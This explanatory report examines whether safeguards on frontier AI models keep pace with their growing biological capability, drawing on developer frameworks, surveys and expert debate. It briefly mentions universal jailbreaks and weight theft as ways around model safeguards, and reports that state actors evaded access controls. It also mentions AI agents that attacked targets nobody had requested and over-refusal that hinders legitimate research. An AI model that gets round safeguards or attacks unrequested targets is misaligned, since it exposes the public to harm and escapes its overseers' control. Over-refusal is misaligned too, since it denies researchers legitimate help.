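# Biological capability in frontier language models and whether safeguards keep pace

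## What biological capability and safeguards mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them on enormous collections of text that include scientific papers, books and online discussions of biology, so the models learn a lot of biology even though nobody set out to build a biology tool. Biological capability is the resulting skill at tasks such as explaining how a disease works, finding an obscure paper, planning an experiment and working out why one failed. Safeguards are the measures that developers and others outside the companies take to stop people from using a model or its output for serious harm.

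Much of biology is dual-use, meaning it can be used both for legitimate work and to cause harm. Someone designing a vaccine and someone hoping to start an outbreak both need to understand how an infection takes hold and how the body fights it, so safe and dangerous knowledge can't be cleanly separated. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey of safeguards by an industry body of leading developers, notes that removing hazardous material from a model's training data tends to remove useful biology too, and that dangerous ability can still emerge from combinations of harmless-looking text.

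Much other knowledge, including computer security, is also dual-use. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for singling out biology. A virus, unlike most weapons, can spread far beyond its first target. Also, cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and common laboratory equipment have lowered material barriers that used to serve as a passive defence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, still considers this a low-probability, high-impact risk, and its staff disagree about how large it is.

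### Knowledge, help and harm

People discussing AI and biology often conflate what a model knows, what a person can do with its help, and how likely anyone is to cause harm. Evidence about one of these leaves most questions about the next unanswered.

Knowledge is the easiest to measure because testers can put questions to the model and mark the answers. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) explains that the company's multiple-choice questions cover information that an attacker would need but that would not be enough for an attack. A model that fails them is therefore less likely to be of much use to an attacker, while a model that passes may or may not be. On several such tests, models now match or beat specialists.

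Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the internet or other ordinary resources alone. It depends on the person as well as the model, so the same answer can help one reader a great deal and another not at all. A working virologist may already know it, and a beginner may be unable to act on it because laboratory skill is partly tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing the work and that is hard to put into writing. A trial in which volunteers write a plan therefore measures something different from a trial in a wet lab, where people handle cells, DNA and other biological material. Anthropic has run both kinds, and calls the written kind an imperfect proxy for the real situation.

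Uplift also depends on what a model is compared with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. With a baseline fixed in the past, a new model can count as giving dangerous help even if an older model that anyone can download gives the same help. Comparing the new model with today's alternatives would show no uplift, because that comparison measures only what a single release changes. The fixed baseline measures how far AI as a whole has changed what people can do.

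Whether a model's help leads to harm depends on whether anyone wants to attack, whether they can get the materials, how long they persist after failures, and whether somebody notices. No test of a model measures these things. Google makes the same point in its model card, where it describes real-world attempts as prone to failure and dependent on restricted tools and materials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model triples the chance that a lone attempt succeeds, from one in a million to three in a million. The danger to the public still depends on how many people try and how bad a success would be. The risk can therefore be small despite a large uplift, or serious despite a small one if very many people have access.

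### Novices, trained biologists and states

Developers sort possible attackers by what they lack. Novices have some scientific education but no experience of this kind of work. They are numerous, so a model that supplied the missing skill could greatly increase the number of people able to cause harm, even if they could only reproduce existing threats. Trained biologists can already do the laboratory work, and the concern is that a model could help them create new and worse threats. States have money, staff and facilities, so they gain least from a model's explanations. But they are the most likely to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

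These differences affect how companies defend their models. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025 to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, it reasoned that the danger from novices comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It argued that they are more likely to get that access through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round a model's safeguards across many requests, than through theft. Google similarly argues that the people who would gain the most uplift are unlikely to be able to steal a model.

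AI companies define "novice" differently. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic gives the example of a person with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Google classifies people by their resources instead of their training. Experiments on volunteers with no scientific education are therefore only partly relevant to the companies' definitions.

### How capability thresholds work

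A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. To set one, the developer identifies a way a catastrophe could happen and works out the minimum ability a model would need to make that catastrophe possible. Staff then test new models, often in versions without safeguards, to see their full ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the stronger safeguards must be ready before release.

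Such tests can easily underestimate a model's capability, since users with more time and better tools may get more out of it than the testers did. For that reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, treats its test results as a floor. It also says that some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold but cannot establish that it has. This asymmetry explains much of what happened in 2025.

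OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biology and chemistry:

- High: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, and this enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have robust safeguards against misuse before outside release, and tighter security around the model.
- Critical: the model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, once someone connects it to laboratory equipment, can take a regulated or novel threat through the full cycle of engineering or synthesis "without human intervention". The duty to have safeguards then begins during development, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

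In this framework, severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document repeats the two levels almost word for word as tiers 2 and 3, but there the company uses a much lower threshold for harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

The High and Critical wording dates from April 2025 and may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing a new version. Cybersecurity prompted the rewrite. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the first model the company placed at Critical reached that level in cybersecurity, not biology.

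Anthropic's scheme has changed more. The company used to define AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required controls. ASL-3 applied to models that could help people with basic technical training towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and it combined limits on a model's use with protection against its theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps "ASL-3" as a name for protections the company already runs. It no longer defines future levels by lists of controls, an approach Anthropic found too rigid, and instead has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

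The lower threshold covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For these systems, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. The upper threshold concerns novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, could use the model in place of a type of specialist of whom perhaps hundreds exist worldwide. Anthropic revised this definition in May 2026. In March 2025 it had also added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes; the current text refers to the sorts of teams that real-world attackers could realistically have.

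A rewrite in February 2026 also changed what the thresholds commit Anthropic to. Earlier versions required the company to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. For the lower threshold, the plan and the recommendation are roughly the same, and Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation continuously. They differ for the upper threshold, where the recommendation is for defences that even well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to break reliably, while Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, along with policy advice to governments on early detection and response.

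Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April 2026, sets one critical capability level for all CBRN weapons. A model reaches "CBRN uplift level 1" when it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift, in a set of reference scenarios, to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The August 2025 wording was narrower, covering models that significantly help a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols and so substantially increase the ability to cause a mass casualty event. The April 2026 version also introduced a lower level, the tracked capability level, for attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". Google sets an alert threshold below the critical level, which is meant to warn the company before a model reaches that level between rounds of testing.

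None of these definitions includes a test score, so deciding whether a model meets one requires judgement. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

### From the first policies to the precautions of 2025

The companies wrote their rules before they had models that the rules would apply to. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first framework that December. OpenAI later said that models at the time were well short of these levels. Under its first framework, OpenAI graded models with their safeguards in place and would deploy only those that scored "medium" or lower. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed in May 2024, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In these documents, the companies warned about where the technology was heading, though there was little evidence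 at the time to support the warnings. A 2023 experiment that Anthropic cites found no statistically significant difference between attack plans people made with language models and those made with the internet alone. The researchers still advised monitoring later models.

The position changed within a few months in 2025. In April, OpenAI still said that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in biology, but that more dangerous systems were close.

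Anthropic moved first, in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Scores had risen so far that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give real uplift to people with a basic scientific education. It called the step precautionary and aimed the new restrictions at a narrow class of weapons-related tasks. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives expected their coming models to reach the High level. On 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run software on a user's behalf, and treated it as High in biology. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which reports the model's tests and safeguards at release, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It argued that earlier models had been on the edge of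 the threshold, and that later improvements, though each looked minor alone, could together take a model over it without any single test showing when.

Seven of the experts OpenAI brought in each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They saw the largest gains for graduate students and researchers with lab experience. But inexperienced users would still need practical skill and critical judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months.

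Google DeepMind acted on 1 August 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but went less far than its rivals. It concluded that the model had reached the early alert threshold for CBRN, left open whether it had reached the critical level, and added further safeguards in the meantime. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on that year's International AI Safety Report, says all three companies strengthened safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. That description of their actions is fair, but Google has never declared that a model has reached the critical level. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, published in July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that its models had still not reached it.

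Three developers with comparable models thus hold different official positions on whether their models have crossed the threshold. Different definitions of the threshold could explain this as easily as differences between the models. Either way, the decisions of 2025 are weak evidence that the models were dangerous, and better evidence that by the middle of that year the tests could no longer confidently rule this out.

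### The layers of protection

Developers do not rely on any one safeguard. The main layers, from the making of the model outwards, are these:

- Filtered training data: the developer removes hazardous biology from the text before training.
- Refusal training: the developer teaches the model to decline dangerous requests.
- Misuse classifiers: separate models read requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous.
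- Account monitoring: software and staff look for suspicious patterns over time and shut down abusive accounts.
- Trusted access: users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked get looser limits.
- Synthesis screening: DNA suppliers check what customers order and who they are.

Filtering and refusal training change the model itself. Classifiers, monitoring and trusted access operate outside the model and work only while the developer controls the system it runs on. A different industry carries out synthesis screening, which applies to customers regardless of which model they consulted, if any.

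Stacking safeguards helps most when they fail independently. If two layers each miss one dangerous request in ten and their failures are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. If the same trick defeats both layers, one in ten still gets through. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends layers with "uncorrelated failure modes". It does not say which combination is best, because researchers are still working out how well each layer withstands new attacks.

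A stricter classifier also blocks more legitimate questions, a fault known as over-refusal that most hinders people who work on infectious disease. The usual remedy is trusted access for vetted users. Anthropic described such a scheme in its October 2024 plans, but in mid-2025 the Forum still listed user identity checks among its experimental or proposed measures. By May 2026 OpenAI was running such a programme. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how it gives vetted developers and US government partners access to a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, for work on biodefence and pandemic preparedness.

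### What "keeping pace" could mean

In the narrowest sense, safeguards keep pace if they are in place by the time a model crosses a threshold. The companies promise this in their frameworks, and by this standard all three were on time in 2025, perhaps early. The standard is lenient because the companies write the thresholds, run most of the tests and can revise both, and because a safeguard that is in place on time may still be weak.

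In a more demanding sense, safeguards keep pace only if they improve fast enough to hold the overall chance of harm steady. As a model becomes more useful to an attacker, each dangerous answer that slips through does more damage, so a filter that keeps missing the same share of requests leaves the public worse off every year. Anthropic comes close to this standard when it recommends that each developer in the industry be able to argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its models.

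Both senses apply to one developer at a time, but a would-be attacker can choose among many. When Google decides whether the remaining risk from a release is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. If a rival offers the same ability with few safeguards, Google's release adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every company followed it, the public's protection could fall to the level of the least careful company. Anthropic gave a version of this worry as its reason for no longer making unconditional promises. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

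In the widest sense, safeguards include society's defences outside the AI models. In a 2026 paper on biodefence, OpenAI wrote that societies will need advanced AI to strengthen their resilience faster than it increases the risk. A country that detects outbreaks quickly, has vaccines ready and checks DNA orders well might meet that standard even if people regularly got round the models' safeguards. Health services, suppliers and governments run most of those defences, on budgets and timetables that no AI developer controls.

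## The case that safeguards are falling behind and the case that they are not

Hardly anyone disputes that frontier models have become much better at biology. The disagreement is over what protects the public, so people can agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions. Those who think protection is falling behind look mainly at the safeguards on the models, which they see as late, voluntary and uneven. Those who think it is adequate look mainly at obstacles outside the models, such as laboratory skill, materials and the scarcity of people who want to attack, and they think most of these obstacles remain. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* comes close to a third view, that nobody can yet tell whether protection is adequate.

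### Why capability may be outrunning protection

A model can become good at virology without its developer aiming for that. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary on a new test of practical laboratory problem-solving, argues that if models are reaching PhD level in other sciences, they will probably reach it in virology too. On that test, OpenAI's o3 model scored in the 95th percentile of expert virologists. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote more generally that AI systems get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. If so, a company that improves its model's mathematics or programming is likely to improve its biology as well, and its safety staff must respond to an ability that nobody planned.

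Biology may not follow the general trend so smoothly. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, draws on interviews and consultations with 21 experts. It reports that progress was still held back by poor data, the complexity of living things and the models' trouble with anything far from their training data. The experts disagreed about how much this matters. Some thought biologists already had the data and only needed AI capable of connecting it, while others thought the data was too messy for major advances. These limits affect specialised tools that predict how a new protein or genome will behave much more than they affect a chatbot that explains known methods and works out why an experiment failed. The by-product argument is therefore strong for help with existing threats but weaker for the invention of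 new ones.

Protection, by contrast, takes deliberate work. A company has to define which questions its model should refuse, prepare training examples, build filters with experts, test them on more examples and install them in every product it sells (AI Frontiers, April 2025). This can take months. A year later, OpenAI was releasing a new version of GPT-5 roughly every six weeks, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, the spring edition of the NTI survey (Teran, 2026). The comparison exaggerates the problem, because a company can carry much of its protection over from one model to the next. But each version may be better at biology than the last, so somebody has to check again whether the old filters are good enough. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, was unsure how well the model's safeguards would withstand attempts to get round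 them.

The April 2025 commentary also warned that no adequate protection was ready. That warning was soon out of date, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took precautions between May and August. Defenders of the companies can fairly say that they acted before anyone had demonstrated harm, but the commentary had also advised against waiting for proof, since work that starts only then starts too late. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) applies the same reasoning to society as a whole and calls for a layered defence before AI-enabled weapons become undeniably advanced.

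Even if every leading company protects its models well, an attacker needs only one capable model without good protection. At the end of 2025, Teran found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all prioritized biological safeguards, but voluntarily and without a common standard for what to restrict. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise considers company frameworks useful but vulnerable to competitive pressure. Rivals can also catch up quickly. Six months after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, an open-source team released a comparable tool that took a quarter of the computing power to train. Less careful developers are often less advanced, so their models give an attacker less help, but this is reassuring only while the lag lasts and only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

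Governments move more slowly than any of these companies. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared governments to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He wrote that four years earlier AI models could barely write a coherent line of code, but now they wrote most of the code that leading developers used, and they had improved about as much in biology. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic called for binding audits of frontier models when the essay came out. The Belfer Center notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal regime for such audits, pre-release reviews or incident reporting.

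Amodei himself made one of the better arguments against hurrying the law when he warned in January that regulation often backfires, especially when the technology is changing quickly, and can coerce sceptics who may turn out to be right. He wanted limited rules while people found out whether the evidence supported stronger ones. Legislatures that act early may write rules for the wrong danger, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may then need years to act. Experts told Teran that the field had made this worse by producing many tests without first deciding how much risk is tolerable. Governments therefore have no agreed point at which they must act on an alarming score.

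The two NTI surveys come closest to an overall verdict from outside the companies. The winter edition found advances outpacing both "governance frameworks and safety measures"; the spring edition found that they were still outpacing governance and that time for effective oversight was running out. These are informed judgements based on interviews and published work, and neither survey measured the gap. The spring finding also covers only rules and oversight, so it leaves open whether a particular company's filters work. The spring edition also illustrates the timing problem. Its main text covers events up to the beginning of April and describes steady, incremental progress. Within weeks, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had changed the situation enough that the published version needed an additional passage on "step-changes".

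### Rare events and the argument for slowing down

People who fear a catastrophe do not need to show that attacks are likely. Few people want to kill strangers in large numbers, and those who do rarely have the skill. In a passage that Transformer quotes from the January essay, Amodei worried that anyone can rent a powerful AI, including "malicious (but otherwise average) people". He thought that if such people had an easy way to kill millions, sooner or later one of them would use it.

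Small yearly risks add up. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one in thirty years would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The chance of four years in a row without one would still be 96%. The lack of a catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT appeared is therefore only weak evidence that the yearly risk is below 1%. It is also no evidence that the risk is as high as 1%, and nobody has a sound way to estimate the real figure.

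The AI Frontiers commentary tries to estimate the size of the change by counting people. A few hundred virologists have trained in top programmes, while hundreds of millions of people can use a chatbot, so it concludes that the chance of a deliberate release has grown by orders of magnitude. This is the weakest step in its case, because it treats access to a model as equivalent to a virologist's skill. The other side denies that equivalence, and the commentary itself accepts that no freely available model could create and release a lethal virus for someone with no expertise.

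In September, Amodei drew a stronger conclusion than before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argued that investing in prevention was no longer enough and that developers must slow the growth of capability so that prevention can keep up. He wants this in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
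2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

He does not propose to stop training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

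Two developments outside biology changed Amodei's mind. AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. A swarm of AI agents also carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei does name bioterrorism among the risks of misuse, and the faster progress applies to biology too if biological skill really is a by-product of general skill. But the essay is much better evidence of alarm about AI systems acting on their own than of any new finding about people using them to make weapons.

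Jason Kaelber works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses jump between species. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) argues that chatbots are not the pivotal tools for designing biological products, so neither slowing their development nor strengthening their safeguards would hold back biological threats the way it might hold back cyberattacks. This is a good objection for new, engineered threats, but a weaker one for a novice trying to reproduce a known threat, who needs explanations and troubleshooting more than design. Chatbots and specialised design tools may also not stay separate. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, told Transformer that he expects people to put biological questions to AI agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language.

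Pacing has a further weakness as a defence against biological attack. Amodei wants to spend most of the time gained on making AI systems safer to build and control, which would not produce vaccines or stockpiles of masks. AI Frontiers argues more directly for delay, saying that limiting access to virology skills lowers the chance of an attack while governments build up protective equipment and plan a rapid response. The benefit then depends on whether governments make those preparations.

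### Why protection may be adequate so far

Quite a few scientists think existing measures are enough, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), the Japanese edition of Jessica Hamzelou's *The specter of AI-enabled bioweapons is a wake-up call for biotech*. The article does not fully endorse that view, and describes preventing misuse as an imperfect game of cat and mouse. The case for the scientists' view starts with how much an attacker needs besides an explanation.

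*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research then available on whether AI adds to biological risk, either through chatbots that supply information and plans or through specialised tools that help with biological design. It compared four published studies of chatbots. One reported that models could help students but did not compare them with the internet. Two others made that comparison and found no statistically significant benefit. The fourth, from Anthropic, reported a minor benefit but gave too little detail for readers to judge it. The paper also found that the design tools often did poorly at known tasks and required real expertise, so any danger from them lay mainly with states and other sophisticated users.

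Peppin and colleagues therefore called for studies of the entire chain of steps from intention to outbreak, with a proper comparison group and realistic conditions. The steps include getting materials, doing the laboratory work, testing and release, and researchers had studied little beyond the first few. Peppin and colleagues also cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. That is still roughly a hundred times the few hundred virologists AI Frontiers uses as its starting point.

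Suppose an attacker must complete five steps, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of success. The overall chance is one in 100,000. If a model makes the first step certain, the overall chance rises to one in 10,000, which is ten times higher but still very small. If the model also helps work out why experiments fail, and so raises the chance at one laboratory step from one in ten to one in two, the overall chance becomes one in 2,000. Whole-chain analysis is therefore reassuring only if AI's help stops at the early, informational steps, because gains at different steps multiply.

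The evidence available in 2024 could not rule that out. The two comparisons with the clearest results involved only 45 and 100 people, so they could have missed a moderate effect, and all the experiments used models now several generations old. Peppin and colleagues said that their findings did not cover future models, that the danger was a future risk rather than an immediate threat, and that dismissing it "would be irresponsible". Citing the paper as evidence that AI poses no biological danger therefore contradicts its conclusion.

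*How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the review by Peppin and colleagues for relying on assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic that the companies soon revised. The post dates OpenAI's reversal to April 2025, but OpenAI first treated a model as High in July. The broader criticism is fair, because the review's description of frontier models was out of date within months. The review's complaint about thin evidence has held up better, because the companies changed position mostly on the basis of rising test scores and their own inability to rule out danger. Early in 2026, a laboratory trial of the kind Peppin and colleagues had wanted found that a mid-2025 model gave novices no significant benefit.

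Most sceptics name physical work as the first obstacle. The epidemiologists Katelyn Jetelina and Claire Dillavou, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), accept that AI can speed up tasks that used to take years of training, but expect hands-on laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. In a survey in the spring, Teran similarly concluded that remotely operated "cloud" laboratories could run particular workflows but could not handle the range of tasks that a human researcher does. In the same survey, however, Teran expects that within two to five years systems will design, test and retrain in a continuous automated cycle, which may remove the need for the laboratory expertise that now limits who can turn a design into something real.

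### Intent, biology and the scale of harm

Terrorists have had access to biological knowledge for a long time and have hardly ever used it. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, Transformer reports, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes that having the skill does not make people want to use it.

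Amodei would reply that this record comes from a world in which few people had both skill and malice. Gaining the skill took years of study, which selected for people with careers to lose, and a chatbot does not require that study. Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks ever, too few to show whether lack of knowledge or something else has been stopping people. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. If they are right, safeguards that check users have a weakness, because a resentful researcher at a respectable laboratory, the sort of person they feared most, might well qualify for trusted access.

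Some biologists go further and argue that biology limits the damage an engineered virus could do. Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes an essay by Claus Wilke, a biologist who has designed viruses on a computer and works on AI for protein design. Wilke argues that lethality and contagiousness generally trade off, that nobody has done the basic science needed to escape the trade-off, and that an AI system could not do it without long and costly experiments. He expects no attack that kills millions for at least a few decades, and doubts that any designed virus could do more damage than COVID-19 did.

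Kaelber thinks such dismissal breeds complacency. He agrees that AI cannot invent a virus from nothing and that an attacker still needs the biological supply chain. But he says AI tools already beat experts at some engineering tasks, which lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, and he expects the teams needed for this to keep shrinking. He recommends a middle course that relies mainly on being able to stop pandemics of viruses scientists already know.

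Wilke and the AI companies disagree less than they appear to. He argues against the idea of a virus that ends civilisation, but accepts that someone might one day use AI to kill hundreds or even a couple of thousand people. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. His upper limit is not reassuring either, since by his own account COVID-19 killed many millions of people. The biological trade-off is a strong reason to doubt scenarios of human extinction, but a much weaker reason to worry less about a novice reproducing a known disease, because the pathogen has already evolved and does not need to be designed.

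### Early action and the cost of caution

The companies' defenders can point to misuse that a developer caught. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases from the preceding months in which people had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. It banned the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its newer models. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the company did not take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat from Claude's help, but that it also said state actors of concern routinely evaded its access controls. The cases offer support to both sides. Anthropic noticed the activity and stopped it, but only after people had gained access, and other cases may have gone undetected.

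Tight limits can also harm people, though the harm is harder to see. Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, every year of delay means more preventable deaths. Kaelber expects biological AI tools to produce cures before they cause harm, and thinks anyone proposing restraint must take that into account. People told Teran that safeguards on the models already often get in the way of well-intentioned research.

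Slowing all frontier development would delay every benefit of AI, including many that have nothing to do with infectious disease. Filtering a narrow class of questions would leave most medicine alone but hinder vaccine developers, because information used to make a vaccine can also help to make a weapon, as a Google DeepMind researcher said in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026). AI Frontiers proposes trusted access as the remedy. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, suggested to Transformer that developers leave the microbiology of infectious disease out of training data. He suspects that the gain in safety would be worth the loss to research. The NTI interviews suggest that many researchers would object.

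### Whether the companies' warnings are self-serving

Many people distrust these warnings because of who issues them. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, describes a loop in which Anthropic builds the most capable model it can, reports on how dangerous such models are, and then asks for audits and limits that only a few companies can afford. The cost of compliance could put a start-up out of business. Trent adds that frightening stories help a company recruit staff and justify its valuation, and that competitors who agree on how fast to improve their products look like a cartel. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, calls Anthropic's approach a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Wilke makes a similar accusation against writers who spread alarm about superviruses to sell subscriptions.

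The incentive is real, but it cannot tell anyone whether the danger is. Trent concedes as much, and says that security specialists should worry about biology and cyberattacks. Nor do the warnings come only from people with models to sell. The NTI surveys reach a similar verdict, and Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% of more than 100 national security experts in a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. (Because the figure combines present and future, it leaves unclear how many thought the risk had already risen.)

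AI companies also have a commercial reason to play down the risk, because they gain when customers and regulators believe their models are safe. Anthropic's denial that its misuse cases showed an imminent threat was convenient as well as cautious. Several of the researchers behind the sceptical review of 2024 worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which had reasons to prefer light regulation. The review could still be right. Critics can find a motive behind almost any statement in this debate, so motive is a poor guide to which ones to believe.

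Independent inspection would be a better guide, and the critics and the companies partly agree on it. Trent strongly opposes coordinated limits on progress but does not object to Anthropic letting outside evaluators into its own offices. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants the public to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for serious national security risks. Evaluators whom a company invites, and can presumably dismiss, would only partly meet that need.

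### Where the two views part

The two sides disagree on five questions, and the answer to one can change how much the others matter. If models do not help people do real laboratory work, for example, weak safeguards are a smaller problem. If models do help, and anyone can download a capable one, even perfect safeguards at the leading companies will not be enough.

1. How fast is biological skill growing? If it follows general ability, the recent acceleration in AI will soon reach biology. If progress depends on scarce laboratory data, developers and governments have longer to prepare, at least against new kinds of threat.
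2. Does the skill pass to people? A high score matters only if someone with the model can do work that would otherwise defeat them. One dispute here is whether tacit knowledge really has to come from practice, or whether a model can put much of it into words.
3. Do the safeguards hold? They have to withstand people who keep trying, on each new model, without driving away the researchers who need help with legitimate work.
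4. Do open-weight models undo them? The answer depends on how far such models lag behind the best protected ones, and on whether they have already become capable enough to be dangerous.
5. Are the barriers outside the models sufficient? Those who think the danger overstated rely on them most, yet Manheim and Batalis both see more to gain from repairing basic biosecurity than from work on AI. Early in 2026, Transformer found that no American law required suppliers to screen DNA orders, and that the government had laid off nearly a quarter of its health department's staff.

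## Whether the gap can be measured

Both camps write as if the gap between capability and protection could be measured, with one calling it large and the other tolerable. A third position, which Transformer's article came close to, is that nobody has defined the gap well enough to say whether it is growing. Someone who holds this position can accept every result the two camps cite and still object to concluding that "safeguards are falling behind" from "models improved this much and safeguards improved that much", because the two improvements are measured in different units.

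Suppose, with invented numbers, that over a year a model's score on a virology test rises from 40% to 60%, and the share of dangerous requests that its safeguards block rises from 90% to 95%. One could conclude that safeguards fell behind, because the score grew by half and the block rate by only about a twentieth, or that they more than kept pace, because the share of dangerous requests getting through halved. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but choosing between these conclusions requires knowing how much more harm a person could do with a model that scores 60% than with one that scores 40%, which neither calculation includes.

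### Scores, refusals and danger

*BioTIER* (2026) introduces a test of refusals and distinguishes such tests, which show whether a model responds to a request, from capability tests and uplift studies. Only uplift studies come close to measuring the danger itself, and they are slow, expensive and ethically constrained. Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, draws on hundreds of papers in the review *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). The review focuses mainly on what the tests measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk.

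The most detailed evidence for the third position comes from *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025). This audit for the research group Epoch AI reviewed what eight developers had published about their tests by June 2025. Benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions that a computer marks, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had come close to the top score on most of the public benchmarks. Such benchmarks cannot register further improvement, so anyone using them to track the gap would see capability level off while the models kept improving. High scores are also ambiguous, as with Google's multiple-choice questions, because benchmarks leave out much of what makes real laboratory work difficult.

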